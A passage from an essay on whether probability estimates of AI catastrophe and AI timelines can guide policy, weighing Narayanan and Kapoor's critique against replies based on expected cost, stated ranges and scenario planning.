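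A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. If a forecaster warns of a 30 percent chance of disaster and governments respond by preventing it, the forecast will look too pessimistic. The forecaster could instead give the probability of disaster if nobody acts, but nobody can score that forecast once somebody acts. Lifland and colleagues admit they were unclear about this. Their documentation implied that they allowed for slowdowns by governments and others, while some of them assumed there would be none. Since August they have forecast what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. That is clearer, but nobody could test their dates after a serious slowdown.

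### Can such probabilities guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, reject the use of these numbers by governments. They are writing about the probability that AI causes human extinction, and argue that a forecaster could justify such a number in only three ways:

- from past cases, but no past event is similar enough;
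- from a reliable theory, as with asteroids, where physics and records of thousands of small impacts show how often large ones should happen;
- from judgement backed by a good record, but a record on elections or test scores doesn't show skill at predicting extinction.

The judgements also differ widely. In the Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. A quarter of these experts said 0.25 percent or less, and a quarter said 12 percent or more. The median superforecaster said 0.38 percent.

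No realistic track record could show which forecasters exaggerate small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives a forecast below 1 percent. With the Brier score, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the better forecaster came out ahead. When the true probability is one in a million, saying 1 percent worsens the expected score by only 0.0001.

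They also argue that a democratic government must be able to explain why it restricts people's freedom, and that "an expert felt that the risk was 10 percent" is not an explanation. They prefer policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible.

This is a strong argument against treating any single figure for extinction as a measurement. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal likewise argues that data on present-day AI don't cover the future systems that people worry about. The argument is weaker against forecasts of when AI will reach a certain capability. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that milestone forecasts can be useful and that skill at them can be measured, though they complain about weak definitions. They agreed with Metaculus's 96 percent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before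 2040, but only because the question defined parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

One reply is that a government can't avoid the question by refusing to state a number. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the AI debate with the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. The engineers had no large statistical trials either, but somebody had to decide whether to launch. Suppose a safety programme would cost $1 billion and halve the chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. On cost alone, it is worth funding if the chance of disaster is above 0.2 percent. A government that accepts these figures and declines the programme is acting as if the chance were below that.

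Governments may have other reasons to decline, such as doubts about the programme or respect for people's rights. So the reply works well for spending on inspectors but less well for a ban on research, where Narayanan and Kapoor's point about justification applies. They also say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. A comment under their essay objects that if nobody can estimate the risk, they can't be confident of that either. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on whoever wants restrictions, which may justify inaction but doesn't support their claim that restrictions would increase the risk.

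Hickman (2024), in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, points out that "negligible" is already an estimate, only a vaguer one. Stating a number also lets other people find mistakes that the word "negligible" would hide. In one of her examples, someone puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million, but would raise that to one in a thousand if AI helped attackers shut down the American power grid for a day. The same person gives such an attack a 1 percent chance. Since 1 percent of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, the original estimate should have been at least ten times higher.

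A range can express this uncertainty. The middle half of the AI experts gave extinction a chance between 0.25 and 12 percent. If the invented disaster had a chance at either end of that range, the $1 billion programme would be worth its cost. A $50 billion ban that reduced the risk equally would be worth its cost only if the chance were above 10 percent, so the range doesn't settle whether to adopt it. At the superforecasters' lowest estimates, which were close to zero, even the $1 billion programme would not be worth its cost.

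Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, also prefers to report a spread, and warns that an average misleads when estimates differ by factors of hundreds. Suppose someone finds chances of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 percent equally believable. The average is 2.8 percent, and almost all of it comes from the highest figure. If the decision has to be the same in all four cases, 2.8 percent is still the right number to use. But the spread also shows that the decision depends on whether the 10 percent figure belongs in the list, so that is the question to investigate next.

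### Planning for a scenario without predicting it

Governments prepare for many events that they don't expect. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI with a war over Taiwan or an attack like that of 11 September 2001. By their standard, a scenario deserves planning if it is plausible, consequential and requires preparation, even if planners haven't agreed on its probability.

Plausibility is a lower standard than the one for a prediction, which is reasonable because preparing can make sense even if the event will probably never happen. But if fifty scenarios are plausible and a government can afford to prepare for only five, it still has to consider how likely each one is. The standard works best for cheap measures that are useful in many futures, such as hiring people who can test AI systems. Sarma and colleagues recognise the danger of stretching it, since the possibility of catastrophe can be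 used to defend almost any spending.

Authors sometimes switch between the two standards. Readers can check for this by supposing that the scenario has only a 2 percent chance and asking which recommendations would still be justified. Testing AI systems before release probably would be. Stopping all large training runs might not be, so anyone who recommends that needs either a higher probability or an estimate of damage large enough to justify it at 2 percent.

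By this test, Sarma and colleagues mostly keep to planning. They advise that safety measures should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. This is meant to avoid the worse mistake, and it makes sense even if those timelines are unlikely. They come closer to prediction when they tell readers to treat the shift towards earlier dates as a real signal, and the doubts about independence apply to that claim.

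*AI 2027* was presented as one possible future, but in August 2026 Kokotajlo also used it to adjust a forecast. If events kept following the scenario at about 75 percent of its speed, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, so he moved his own date one month earlier. Comparing a scenario with events is a legitimate way to learn, but a scenario used to support a date has to meet the standard for predictions. It also isn't independent support, because much the same people wrote the scenario and built the model.

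Narayanan and Kapoor also move between the standards. Choosing policies that help even if the risk is negligible is a planning rule, but it covers only the low end of the range of possible risk. The comment under their essay suggests also asking whether the policies would still help if the risk were high.

Sempere warns that scenario planning could be even worse than forecasting, because planners may assume they know the shape of events and have no way of noticing that none of their scenarios fits. Planners can partly guard against this by including scenarios in which their own expectations are wrong. Sarma and colleagues name one, a long stagnation caused by technical limits, tighter credit or a public backlash, and say it would substantially change the strategic landscape. But they don't develop it in detail, so a planner who relied on their report would be better prepared for AI to arrive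 early than for it to stall.
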